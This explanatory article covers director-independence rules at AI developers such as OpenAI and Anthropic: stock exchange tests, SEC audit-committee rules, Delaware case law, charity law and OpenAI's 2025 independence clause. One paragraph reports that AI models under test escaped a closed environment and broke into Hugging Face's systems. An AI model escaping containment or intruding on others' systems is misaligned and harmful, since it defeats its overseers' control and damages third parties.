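# Board independence and conflict-of-interest rules at AI developers

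## What is an independent director, and why does the question matter for AI developers?

An independent director is a board member with no tie to the company or its managers that could distort the director's judgment. Stock exchanges, courts and charity regulators rely on such directors to keep a check on the people who run an organisation, though each applies its own test of who qualifies. The idea grew out of ordinary corporate worries, such as executives setting their own pay or hiding bad accounts.

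At companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, independence has taken on a further purpose. Their boards oversee revenue, fundraising and growth, like other boards, but some of their directors also have a say in whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. Delaying a release costs the company money, so a director who profits from its sales may struggle to judge a model's dangers fairly.

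### What boards and directors do

Shareholders own a company but rarely run it. They usually elect a board of directors, which meets several times a year to choose the chief executive, approve the largest commitments and monitor results. Executives run the daily business and answer to the board. One person can do both jobs. Sam Altman is both chief executive and a director of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei holds the same two positions at Anthropic. Most other directors serve part-time and have careers elsewhere. Boards look for people who know the business, and these people are often its customers, suppliers or investors.

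A board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Even a director with no financial ties may face consequences for opposing a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

Boards hand detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject. An audit committee checks the accounts, a compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a nominating committee proposes new directors. Executives on these committees would be checking their own figures, setting their own pay or choosing their own supervisors. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, subject to conditions. One condition in the California Attorney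 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) reserves every seat on OpenAI's audit, compensation and nominating committees for independent directors.

Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves, ask questions and take enough time over a decision. A director who votes to release a model without looking at the safety tests raises a duty-of-care problem. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act for the organisation, not for themselves or another employer. A director who studies the tests thoroughly but votes for release because her own firm needs the product raises a loyalty problem. Independence rules address only loyalty, so a director can satisfy them without being diligent or expert.

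### OpenAI's two boards and Anthropic's public benefit corporation

A director's duty of loyalty differs between a charity, where directors serve a charitable purpose, and a business with shareholders. A public benefit corporation falls between the two. It is a for-profit company with ordinary investors, but its directors must balance the investors' financial interests against a public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Delaware's statute does not set how much weight each should get, so directors have wide discretion, and the company's decisions depend heavily on who they are.

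OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and now has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It also held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so the charity's wealth depends on the business it supervises. Most Foundation directors sit on both boards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. Both organisations' mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically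 valuable work, benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' returns, as the Delaware Department of Justice explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On other business, they balance competing interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do.

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has one board and no parent charity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, states that the company's public purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the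 other three directors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By then the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Bills on that scale make every month without a new product expensive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. The board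 has the authority to hold him to that promise.

### Conflicts of interest and lack of independence

A conflict of interest is a competing interest in a particular decision. For example, a director who owns an office building that the company wants to rent has a conflict when the board votes on the lease, but not when it votes on unrelated matters. She would usually disclose the interest and, if it is serious, recuse herself from both the discussion and the vote.

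A director lacks independence when he has a standing tie to a person or company that exists before any particular decision comes up. If his firm earns most of its income from the company on whose board he sits, that tie is present when the board votes on a launch date, debates prices or reviews the chief executive. Recusal works poorly because he would have to keep leaving the room. The board can instead end the tie, keep him off sensitive committees, or stop counting him as independent.

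Board independence and conflict-of-interest rules overlap in practice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His tie to one developer therefore also keeps him out of the centre's evaluations of other companies' models.

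Corporate lawyers tend to handle directors' outside business ties one conflict at a time. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, described the custom in 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast episode *OpenAI*: directors disclose their interests, and their colleagues decide whether anyone should step aside. He thought this was probably not enough for OpenAI, where much of several directors' personal wealth depended on what the company might do commercially. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that many people qualified to sit on such a board will have some indirect exposure to OpenAI, and that a board that excluded them all could find it hard to recruit from the technology industry.

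### Independent from what?

An independent director is independent from something in particular, which in an ordinary company is management. Shareholders fear that executives will overpay themselves or conceal failures, so they want directors who do not owe their jobs to those executives. Shareholders don't worry about directors owning shares in that setting. It may even help, because a director who owns shares loses money when managers waste the company's money.

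Safety decisions change the problem, because managers and shareholders can both gain from an early release while outsiders bear the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition could not establish whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had known about earlier containment failures. Much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no representative on OpenAI's board. A director whose only qualification was independence from management would not necessarily have had a reason to put Hugging Face's safety ahead of OpenAI's schedule.

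Safety decisions therefore call for independence from the company's commercial success too. Directors have this independence if their income, wealth and business do not depend on the company's sales, launches or share price. Shareholders do not have it, and neither do many customers and suppliers, even if they have never worked for the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, chief executive of the online bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, to its board, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Neither is an OpenAI manager, but both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain regards these ties as a possible source of conflicts. The strength of such a tie depends on how much the bank spends, how easily it could switch to another supplier, and how much its chief executive's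 own results depend on the product, and a customer profile does not establish these facts.

Directors who are independent of the AI industry as a whole are even harder to find. A director may have no dealings with the company but own shares in chipmakers or power stations whose value depends on continued spending on AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin gave the example of Adebayo Ogunlesi, an OpenAI director with large investments in energy and infrastructure, who might gain from the AI boom whichever developer led it. The same reasoning could apply to a scientist whose funding depends on enthusiasm for the field. Applied broadly enough, it would disqualify almost everyone with relevant knowledge, so any workable rule has to allow some indirect interests.

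### An invented example: three months or $2 billion

Board committees sometimes have to decide whether to delay a model. In OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. Not For Private Gain, which quoted the testimony, noted that the public does not know when or why this happened. The following fictional case shows what can be at stake for the people making such a decision.

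Suppose a developer has finished a new model. In tests, the model nearly always refused to help with a cyberattack, but in a handful of runs it produced working instructions. The testers disagree about whether those runs reveal a real danger or a fault in the test. Finding out would take three months, and the delay would cost the developer $2 billion, about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tech Portal put at $16.96 billion. Four directors must vote on whether to delay the release.

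The chief executive would lose part of her bonus, some of the value of her shares and perhaps the confidence of investors she had promised the launch to. She would also have to admit that the tests her staff designed had failed to settle the question. She is not independent of management, because she is part of it, or of the company's commercial success, because her pay depends on it.

The second director heads a software firm and has already promised his clients a product that runs on the model. A three-month delay could send some of them to a rival. He is independent of management, since he has never worked for the developer and does not report to its chief executive, but he is not independent of the developer's commercial success, because his own launch depends on the developer's.

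The third mainly lacks independence from the AI industry as a whole, because she has invested heavily in a supplier that sells chips to every large AI developer. Delaying one model would barely affect the supplier's sales. But if the reason for the delay became public, and regulators or other developers grew cautious, spending on chips could fall across the industry and reduce the value of her investment.

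The academic holds no shares and has no contracts or research money from the field, so he has all three kinds of independence. He could still lose his seat if the people who choose directors wanted faster decisions, and he relies on the chief executive's staff to explain the test results. He also loses nothing from delay, so he may think too little about the people the model would help.

Any of the four could vote either way in good faith. The head of the software firm, for example, might fear the scandal of selling a dangerous product more than he fears the wait. But because of the ties, other people can't tell whether a vote for release is based on the test results or on money. The number of independent directors also depends on the rule. If only employment matters, three of the four are independent, which gives the board an independent majority, but only the academic is independent if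 business dealings and investments matter as well.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent directors. They may not be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The ban on employees is easy to apply, but the rest of the standard is in dispute, including whether it rules out a customer's contract, shares in a chipmaker or a long friendship with the chief executive. It is also unclear whether the test concerns the judgment of the particular director, who may be known for speaking his mind, or that of an ordinary person with the same interests at stake. The California Attorney General left the decision to OpenAI Group's own board, so the directors rule on one another's ties. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on the company to publish which directors it counts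 as independent and what standard it applies.

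## How do stock exchanges, courts and charity law test independence?

Directors of American listed companies rule on one another's ties, as OpenAI Group's directors do, but within limits set by the stock exchanges. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) tightened those limits in 2003, after outside directors at Enron and WorldCom had failed to stop large accounting frauds. Courts and charity regulators have their own tests, so a judge can find a director too close to the chief executive to be independent even if the director meets a stock exchange's test.

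### The exchange rules

A company that lists its shares on either exchange normally needs a majority of independent directors. Its board formally decides whether each director is independent, a decision known as an independence determination. The board first checks a list of bright-line tests, which automatically disqualify a director when a stated fact holds. If none of them applies, the board must still judge whether some other relationship prevents the director from being independent.

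The bright-line tests in Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2) and in section 303A.02 of the NYSE manual are largely the same. Most have a three-year look-back, so the tie continues to disqualify a director for three years after it ends. On both exchanges, a director is not independent in any of these cases:

- The company employs the director, or did so in the last three years.
- A close relative is one of the company's executive officers, or was in the last three years.
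- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years. Fees for serving on the board do not count, and neither does a relative's pay for an ordinary job at the company.
- The director or a close relative is a partner in the company's outside audit firm, or worked on its audit there in the last three years.
- The director or a close relative is an executive of another company, and one of this company's executives helps to set pay there, or did so in the last three years.
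- The company does a large amount of business with an organisation where the director, or a close relative, holds a position that the rule covers.

Close relatives include spouses, parents, children, siblings and in-laws, plus anyone who shares the director's home. Cousins and close friends who live elsewhere do not count.

The two exchanges differ most on business payments. Nasdaq disqualifies a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of another organisation if payments between it and the listed company, in either direction, exceeded 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more, in the current year or any of the past three. NYSE's test covers any current employee of the other company. Its limit is 2% of that company's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more, regardless of which side pays.

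Suppose a customer's chief executive sits on a developer's board, and the customer pays the developer $500 million a year. The developer has $20 billion in revenue and the customer has $18 billion. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, which is $1 billion here, so she passes. NYSE's limit is 2% of the customer's revenue, or $360 million, so she fails.

The results change with the size of the other company. The table keeps the developer's revenue at $20 billion throughout.

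| Yearly payment | Nasdaq limit | NYSE limit | The other company's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with $18 billion in revenue pays $500 million | $1 billion | $360 million | Passes Nasdaq, fails NYSE |
| Customer with $600 million in revenue pays $500 million | $1 billion | $12 million | Passes Nasdaq, fails NYSE |
| Customer with $600 billion in revenue pays $10 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion | Fails Nasdaq, passes NYSE |
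| Supplier with $400 billion in revenue receives $7 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion | Passes both |

The $600 million customer spends five-sixths of its revenue with the developer, so its chief executive would have a strong reason not to anger the people who set the price. She is still well within Nasdaq's limit, because Nasdaq compares the payment with the developer's revenue, not her own firm's. NYSE's test has the opposite weakness and passes the head of a giant customer that provides half of the developer's income. The supplier's chief executive passes both exchanges' tests, although the developer spends the equivalent of 35% of its revenue with his company. AI developers buy computing on this scale from a few very large companies, so this gap matters more for them than for most businesses.

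A limit based on revenue also rises as a developer grows. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, a customer could pay it about $3.4 billion a year before Nasdaq's test disqualified the customer's executives from counting as independent. A percentage doesn't measure how much the director personally has at stake, either.

The payment tests do not cover some other ties. Both apply only to current positions, so the customer's chief executive could pass within days of retiring. A person who sits on the customer's board but does not work there also passes. An investment in the developer's shares is not a payment for goods or services, so an executive of a firm that has invested billions in the developer may have no disqualifying payment to report.

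### What the board must judge for itself

The exchanges leave the board to judge these remaining ties. Under Nasdaq's rule, a director is not independent if she has a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with her independent judgment. NYSE requires the board to find that the director has "no material relationship" with the company, either directly or through an organisation that deals with it. Its commentary advises boards to consider ties including commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family ones, and to weigh them from the other organisation's side as well as the director's. A board could therefore find that the supplier's chief executive is not independent even though he meets every numerical limit.

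This general test is broad, but NYSE's commentary narrows its purpose: "the concern is independence from management". NYSE therefore does not treat even a large shareholding, by itself, as a bar to independence, and Nasdaq takes the same position. Similarly, under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict when the board balances profit against the company's public purpose. A director with most of her wealth in an AI developer can thus be independent under the listing rules even if she would lose a great deal from a model's delay.

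In the invented vote on whether to delay a model, the chief executive is the only director the exchanges would certainly disqualify. The head of the software firm would pass or fail depending on how much his firm pays. The investor in chips would pass the bright-line tests because she owns shares in a supplier but neither works for it nor controls it. The academic would pass too, on NYSE even if the developer donated heavily to his university, because NYSE does not count gifts to tax-exempt organisations as payments. The company would have to disclose large gifts if he were an executive officer of the university, and the board would still have to consider whether the gifts affected his independence.

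Securities rules require a listed company to name the directors it considers independent and to describe the kinds of relationships its board took into account. Investors can then compare the board's conclusion with the facts behind it. OpenAI has no such duty because its shares aren't listed, so its critics had to ask for a list.

### The stricter test for audit committees

Members of the audit committee, the directors who check a company's accounts, face a tougher test. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, requires exchanges to refuse a listing to any company whose audit committee does not meet Rule 10A-3. eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* bars members from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from pay for board work. There is no minimum sum, so a $10,000 consulting contract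 disqualifies a director who would pass the exchanges' $120,000 test. The ban also covers fees paid to the member's spouse or minor children, or to a law firm, bank, accounting firm or consultancy in which the member is a partner or executive.

An audit committee member also may not be an affiliate of the company, meaning someone who controls it, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A director who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is deemed not to control the company. Owning more than 10% does not automatically make a director an affiliate.

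Rule 10A-3 is strict but covers a narrow set of ties. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains that the SEC applied the ban on fees only to current relationships and did not cover other commercial relationships, expecting the exchanges to add their own restrictions. The chief executive whose firm pays the developer $500 million for software does not breach the rule, because she takes no fee from the developer, but a lawyer would breach it if his firm billed the developer for one afternoon's advice. Audit committee members must also pass the exchange's ordinary independence test, which the chief executive would fail on NYSE.

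Rule 10A-3 has an exemption that suits companies like OpenAI, where the parent and subsidiary have overlapping boards. A director may sit on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate without losing independence, if she otherwise meets the test and receives only ordinary directors' pay from each. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, an outside director who also served on the OpenAI Foundation's board could therefore join the audit committee. The exemption does not settle whether she can judge one organisation fairly while serving the other.

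NYSE adds a less strict test for compensation committee members. The board must consider where a prospective member's income comes from, including any consulting fees from the company, and whether the member is an affiliate. None of these facts automatically disqualifies a director under this provision.

### Exemptions for controlled and newly listed companies

A controlled company is one in which a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. NYSE and Nasdaq allow such a company to operate without a majority of independent directors and without fully independent nominating and compensation committees. The definition of an independent director stays the same. Rule 10A-3 still requires a controlled company to have an independent audit committee.

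The exemption makes sense if independent directors are mainly there to restrain managers on behalf of scattered shareholders, because a majority holder can replace a bad chief executive without the directors' help. It makes less sense if the directors are also meant to protect the safety of people outside the company, because nothing ensures that the majority holder will give those people's interests any weight.

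The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, so if OpenAI Group listed with its present structure, the exchange would probably exempt it from having a majority of independent directors. California's memorandum would still require that majority. Anthropic might also qualify for the exemption, because its co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes for the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not elect.

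Newly listed companies, whoever controls them, have a year from listing to give their boards an independent majority. Their audit committees need one independent member at the start, a majority within 90 days of the date their registration takes effect, and only independent members within a year. Even without the controlled-company exemption, Anthropic's board would therefore not need an independent majority until November 2027.

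### Friendship, gratitude and shared institutions in Delaware's courts

Stock exchange rules classify a director as independent or not in advance, for every matter that might come up. Delaware judges decide whether a director could be impartial about a particular person or deal, usually after a shareholder has sued. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* notes that directors' duties of care and loyalty come from court decisions and not from statute, which gives judges more freedom than an exchange has.

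Most of these disputes arise in derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or executives on the company's behalf. Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring it, a step known as demand. A court excuses demand if at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly, either because they personally stand to gain or lose or because they are too close to someone who does. The shareholder must show this at the start of the case, before questioning anyone under oath.

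In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Monica Beam, a shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company, sued Stewart for the harm the company suffered after Stewart's sale of shares in another firm, ImClone, led to a criminal investigation. Beam argued that several outside directors were too friendly with Stewart to consider suing her. They moved in the same social circles, one had attended a wedding party with her, and a magazine had described their friendship. Stewart also held about 94% of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court found these facts insufficient. It said that friendship could destroy a director's independence, but that the shareholder needed facts suggesting the director would be more willing to risk their own reputation than their relationship with Stewart.

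A year earlier, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, had reached the opposite result on ties that involved even less personal contact. In *In re Oracle* (2003), the software company's board asked two directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate claims that its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors had traded on inside information. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the investigators. Another was a Stanford graduate who had donated heavily to the university. Ellison had also given Stanford money and was considering much larger gifts.

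The professors had tenure and did not depend on any of these donors for their pay. They recommended that the court end the suit, but Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to rely on their recommendation. He reasoned that people act from loyalty, friendship and collegiality as well as greed, and that accusing a colleague or a major benefactor of insider trading would be a heavy social burden. He did not rule that the accused were guilty, and they won the case the following year.

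*Beam* and *Oracle* differ partly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. In *Beam*, the court presumed that Stewart's directors were independent, and the shareholder had to overcome that presumption. The professors in *Oracle* made up a special litigation committee, a group of directors that can seek to end a shareholder's suit, and such a committee has to prove its own independence. If a friendship is ambiguous, the side with the burden of proof will tend to lose.

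A director's gratitude decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries was contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder claimed that the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety. The trial court held that he was one director short of the number he needed to proceed without the board's consent. The director in question was W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years.

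Rankin started as an assistant to a member of the Kruse family, which ran the company, and rose under the family's leadership. The family also led a campaign to name a local college building after him. The trial court thought him independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether to separate the posts of chief executive and chairman. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a person can oppose a friend on how to organise a board and still be unwilling to sue him. It let the case continue, both on Rankin's independence and on the claim that the board had failed to monitor safety.

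An exchange would have stopped counting Rankin's employment three years after he retired, but his debt of gratitude to the family had no time limit. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer's director who owes his career to the chief executive, or whose university laboratory depends on the founders' donations. But it would be of little use to the public before a model's release, because a judge rules only after somebody with the right to sue has done so. The plaintiff must also first find out about ties that the people involved may have kept private.

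### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware judges used to treat the exchange tests as useful but not binding evidence. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of two directors partly because their board had not classified them as independent under Nasdaq's rules. It added that the exchange standards and Delaware's standard would not always match.

Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), signed in March 2025, gave the exchange tests much more weight by rewriting section 144 of the state's *General Corporation Law*. Under section 144(d)(2), if the board of a company with exchange-listed shares has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that she is disinterested in any act or transaction to which she is not a party. If a controlling shareholder is involved, the board must apply the same criteria to her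 ties with that shareholder.

A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest in the matter or a material relationship with someone who has one. The Delaware Code defines a material relationship to include family, financial, employment and other ties that one could reasonably expect to impair a director's objectivity. Friendship and gratitude can still count, but the plaintiff needs better evidence of them. Under another provision, a director's nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against her.

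In the worked example, the customer's chief executive meets Nasdaq's payment limit but not NYSE's 2% limit. If the developer is listed on Nasdaq and its board finds her independent, Delaware courts now apply a heightened presumption that she is. If it is listed on NYSE, she gets no such presumption. The difference between the two limits can therefore affect whether a shareholder's suit survives.

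Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the constitutionality of SB 21 in a suit over a $117 million purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder. He argued that the new law unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The unanimous decision in *Rutledge v. Clearway* left the amendments in force even for older transactions, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025.

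*Rutledge* settled whether the law was valid but left open how hard the presumption would be to overcome. Vice Chancellor Lori Will first addressed that question in *Ayers v. Foley* on 15 June 2026. Shareholders had challenged a $50 million grant of shares to a financial company's founder and chairman, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). The board had classified nine of its 11 members as independent under NYSE's rules. The plaintiff pointed to directors who sat on other boards with the founder, shared investments with him and had other business ties to him.

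Will ruled that the presumption applies to disputes about demand as well as to section 144's special procedures for conflicted transactions. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, explain that she read "substantial" as a requirement about the quality of the facts, so a long list of minor connections was not enough. She found the founder's ties to the directors insufficiently material. An unjust enrichment claim could still proceed against all the directors, according to National Law Review.

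Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, call the decision welcome comfort for directors. It makes a suit like *Marchand* harder for a shareholder worried about safety, who must also show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The presumption now helps a listed company's directors on that point. Rankin's long career and the building in his name might still be substantial enough to overcome the presumption. Shared investments and seats on the same boards, which are common among technology executives, look much weaker after *Ayers*. But *Ayers* is one trial court decision about pay, and the court did not decide whether the presumption would help a special litigation committee like Oracle's.

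The presumption applies only to companies with exchange-listed shares. It can protect Anthropic's directors if their board has determined that they meet Nasdaq's criteria. Unless OpenAI Group lists its shares, its directors do not have the presumption, and a court would assess their ties under the older cases.

### Charity law and the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders and will never be listed on a stock exchange. Charity law is designed more to stop insiders from taking a charity's money than to stop managers from cheating investors, so its independence tests focus on pay.

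Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code limits financially interested people to 49% of a charity's board. A director is interested if the charity has paid them for services within the previous twelve months, as an employee or contractor. The director's close relatives are interested too. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. If a board breaks the limit, a court can order the charity to add or remove directors.

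The section would do little about the ties in dispute at OpenAI. It covers only payments from the charity itself, so an executive whose whole salary came from OpenAI Group would not count as "interested" under its plain wording. Nor would a customer or an investor with billions of dollars in AI companies. People on the charity's payroll could also hold up to 49% of the board seats.

Section 5227 does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is incorporated in Delaware. It covers charities incorporated in California, which the state calls nonprofit public benefit corporations. These are unrelated to Delaware's public benefit corporations, which are for-profit. Delaware's corporation law sets no minimum number of independent directors for a charity. California's attorney general still supervises charitable assets in the state, wherever the charity was incorporated, and that authority gave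 California a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Through the resulting memorandum, California could impose conditions that were not available under section 5227.

Another California statute, the Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, does apply to charities from other states that operate in California. It requires those with at least $2 million in annual revenue to have an audit committee that excludes staff and anyone with a material financial interest in an entity that does business with the charity. The financial-interest rule is broader than most of the exchanges' bright-line tests, since it has no percentage limit and can cover a shareholding in a supplier. But it applies only to the audit committee, so a member of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have the same interest without breaching it.

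Federal tax law has a wider definition that covers the whole board. Charities report each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, which includes the number of independent voting directors. A director counts as independent only if she meets all of these conditions throughout the year:

- Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid her as an officer or employee.
- She did not receive more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, apart from expenses and reasonable directors' pay.
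- Neither she nor a family member took part in a transaction with the charity that it must report on Schedule L, the form's list of dealings with insiders.
- Neither she nor a family member took part in a transaction of the same type and size with a related organisation.

This definition applies to the Foundation because federal tax rules cover a public charity wherever it was incorporated. It is more useful than section 5227 because it includes the words "related organisation". The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's board suggests that the two are related for tax purposes. If they are, an executive on OpenAI Group's payroll is not an independent director of the Foundation.

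Business ties are harder to classify because Schedule L concentrates on dealings with directors, their families and companies in which they own a large share. A director who is chief executive of one of OpenAI Group's customers, but doesn't own a large share of it, might have nothing to report, however large the contract. The IRS also sets no minimum number of independent directors. A charity can report that it has none and still have completed the form correctly, although donors and regulators may question this.

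### Which tests apply to OpenAI and Anthropic

The table shows how these tests apply after Anthropic's listing and while OpenAI remains private. OpenAI's own independence clause is separate from these tests and already binds OpenAI Group.

| Test | Ties it covers | Ties it misses | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2) | Recent employment, pay above $120,000, executives in the family, payments above 5% of the recipient's revenue | Shareholdings, friendships and smaller payments, unless the board judges them disqualifying | Only if OpenAI Group lists there | Now, with a year to reach an independent majority and a possible controlled-company exemption |
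| NYSE section 303A.02 | Much the same, but payments above 2% of the other company's revenue and any current employee of that company | Payments from giant customers, shareholdings and friendships, unless the board finds them material | Only if OpenAI Group lists there | No |
| SEC Rule 10A-3 | Any consulting or advisory fee, and control of the company | Past ties and ordinary sales contracts | OpenAI Group's audit committee, on listing | Audit committee now, with up to a year for full compliance |
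| Delaware case law | Friendship, gratitude and shared institutions, if strong enough | Ties that a plaintiff cannot document, and decisions that nobody challenges | OpenAI Group now | Now |
| Section 144(d)(2), from SB 21 | Material interests and relationships that a plaintiff can support with substantial facts | Weaker evidence of social and business ties | OpenAI Group, on listing | Now, for directors whom the board finds independent under Nasdaq's criteria |
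| California section 5227 | Pay from the charity for work other than board service, and relatives of those who receive it | Pay from a subsidiary, shareholdings and customer contracts | No, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation | No, because it is not a charity |
| California Nonprofit Integrity Act | Staff, and financial interests in entities that do business with the charity | Everyone outside the audit committee | The Foundation's audit committee now | No |
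| IRS Form 990 | Pay from the charity or related organisations, and reportable dealings with insiders | Friendships and many ties through an employer | The Foundation must report a number now, with no minimum | No |

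## How narrowly or broadly can OpenAI's independence standard be read?

While OpenAI Group's shares remain unlisted, its main rule on director independence is a two-sentence clause in the October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware. If the clause excludes only employees and managers, eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors are independent. If it also excludes everyone with a commercial tie to OpenAI or its market, only three are independent, and the board lacks the independent majority the agreements require.

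### OpenAI's 2019 standard

OpenAI used a different kind of rule before 2025. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that limited investors' returns to a multiple of their investment, at most 100 times for the earliest investors. Profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The announcement allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the new company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees. If three directors on a board of seven held stakes, the other four would have decided alone whether to pay investors or keep the money for research.

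This standard was easy to apply, because a director either held a stake or did not. But it covered only stakes in OpenAI's own company. A director could run a company that was a large customer of OpenAI, or own one of its suppliers, and still vote on everything. The gap mattered little in 2019, when OpenAI did not yet sell a commercial product.

By 2023, OpenAI described its board on its website as majority independent and said that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. The December 2024 restructuring plan did not mention an independent majority, and Delaware law does not require a public benefit corporation to have one, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out. The attorneys general reworded the requirement and included it in their agreements.

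The 2025 clause is broader than the 2019 limits because it covers any relationship or interest that could affect a director's judgment. It is also less certain, because the board decides whether an interest such as owning OpenAI shares matters. Under the 2019 limits, a director who owned shares would have lost her vote on some decisions.

### The wording of the clause

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed sets the standard. It first requires a majority of the directors of OpenAI Group, which the memorandum calls the PBC, to be independent, so a board of nine needs at least five independent directors. The next sentence describes an independent director, and nearly every phrase in it is open to interpretation.

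Independent directors may not be "employees or members of management". Altman fails this bright-line test because he is chief executive. The phrase has no look-back period, so an executive could pass this part of the test days after retiring. A consultant who worked full-time for OpenAI under contract might also pass. The paragraph doesn't specify whose employees it means. It clearly covers OpenAI Group's, but the OpenAI Foundation also has staff, and their independence could be questioned because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group.

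An independent director must also have no harmful "relationship or interest". In ordinary use, a relationship is a tie to a person or organisation, such as a contract, marriage or friendship, and an interest is something the director stands to gain or lose, such as the value of an investment. The paragraph does not limit relationships to those with OpenAI itself, so it could cover a tie to Altman, to a competitor, or to Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI. The exchanges' general tests refer only to relationships, and both exchanges accept large shareholdings, so the word "interest" in California's wording can reach investments that their tests do not.

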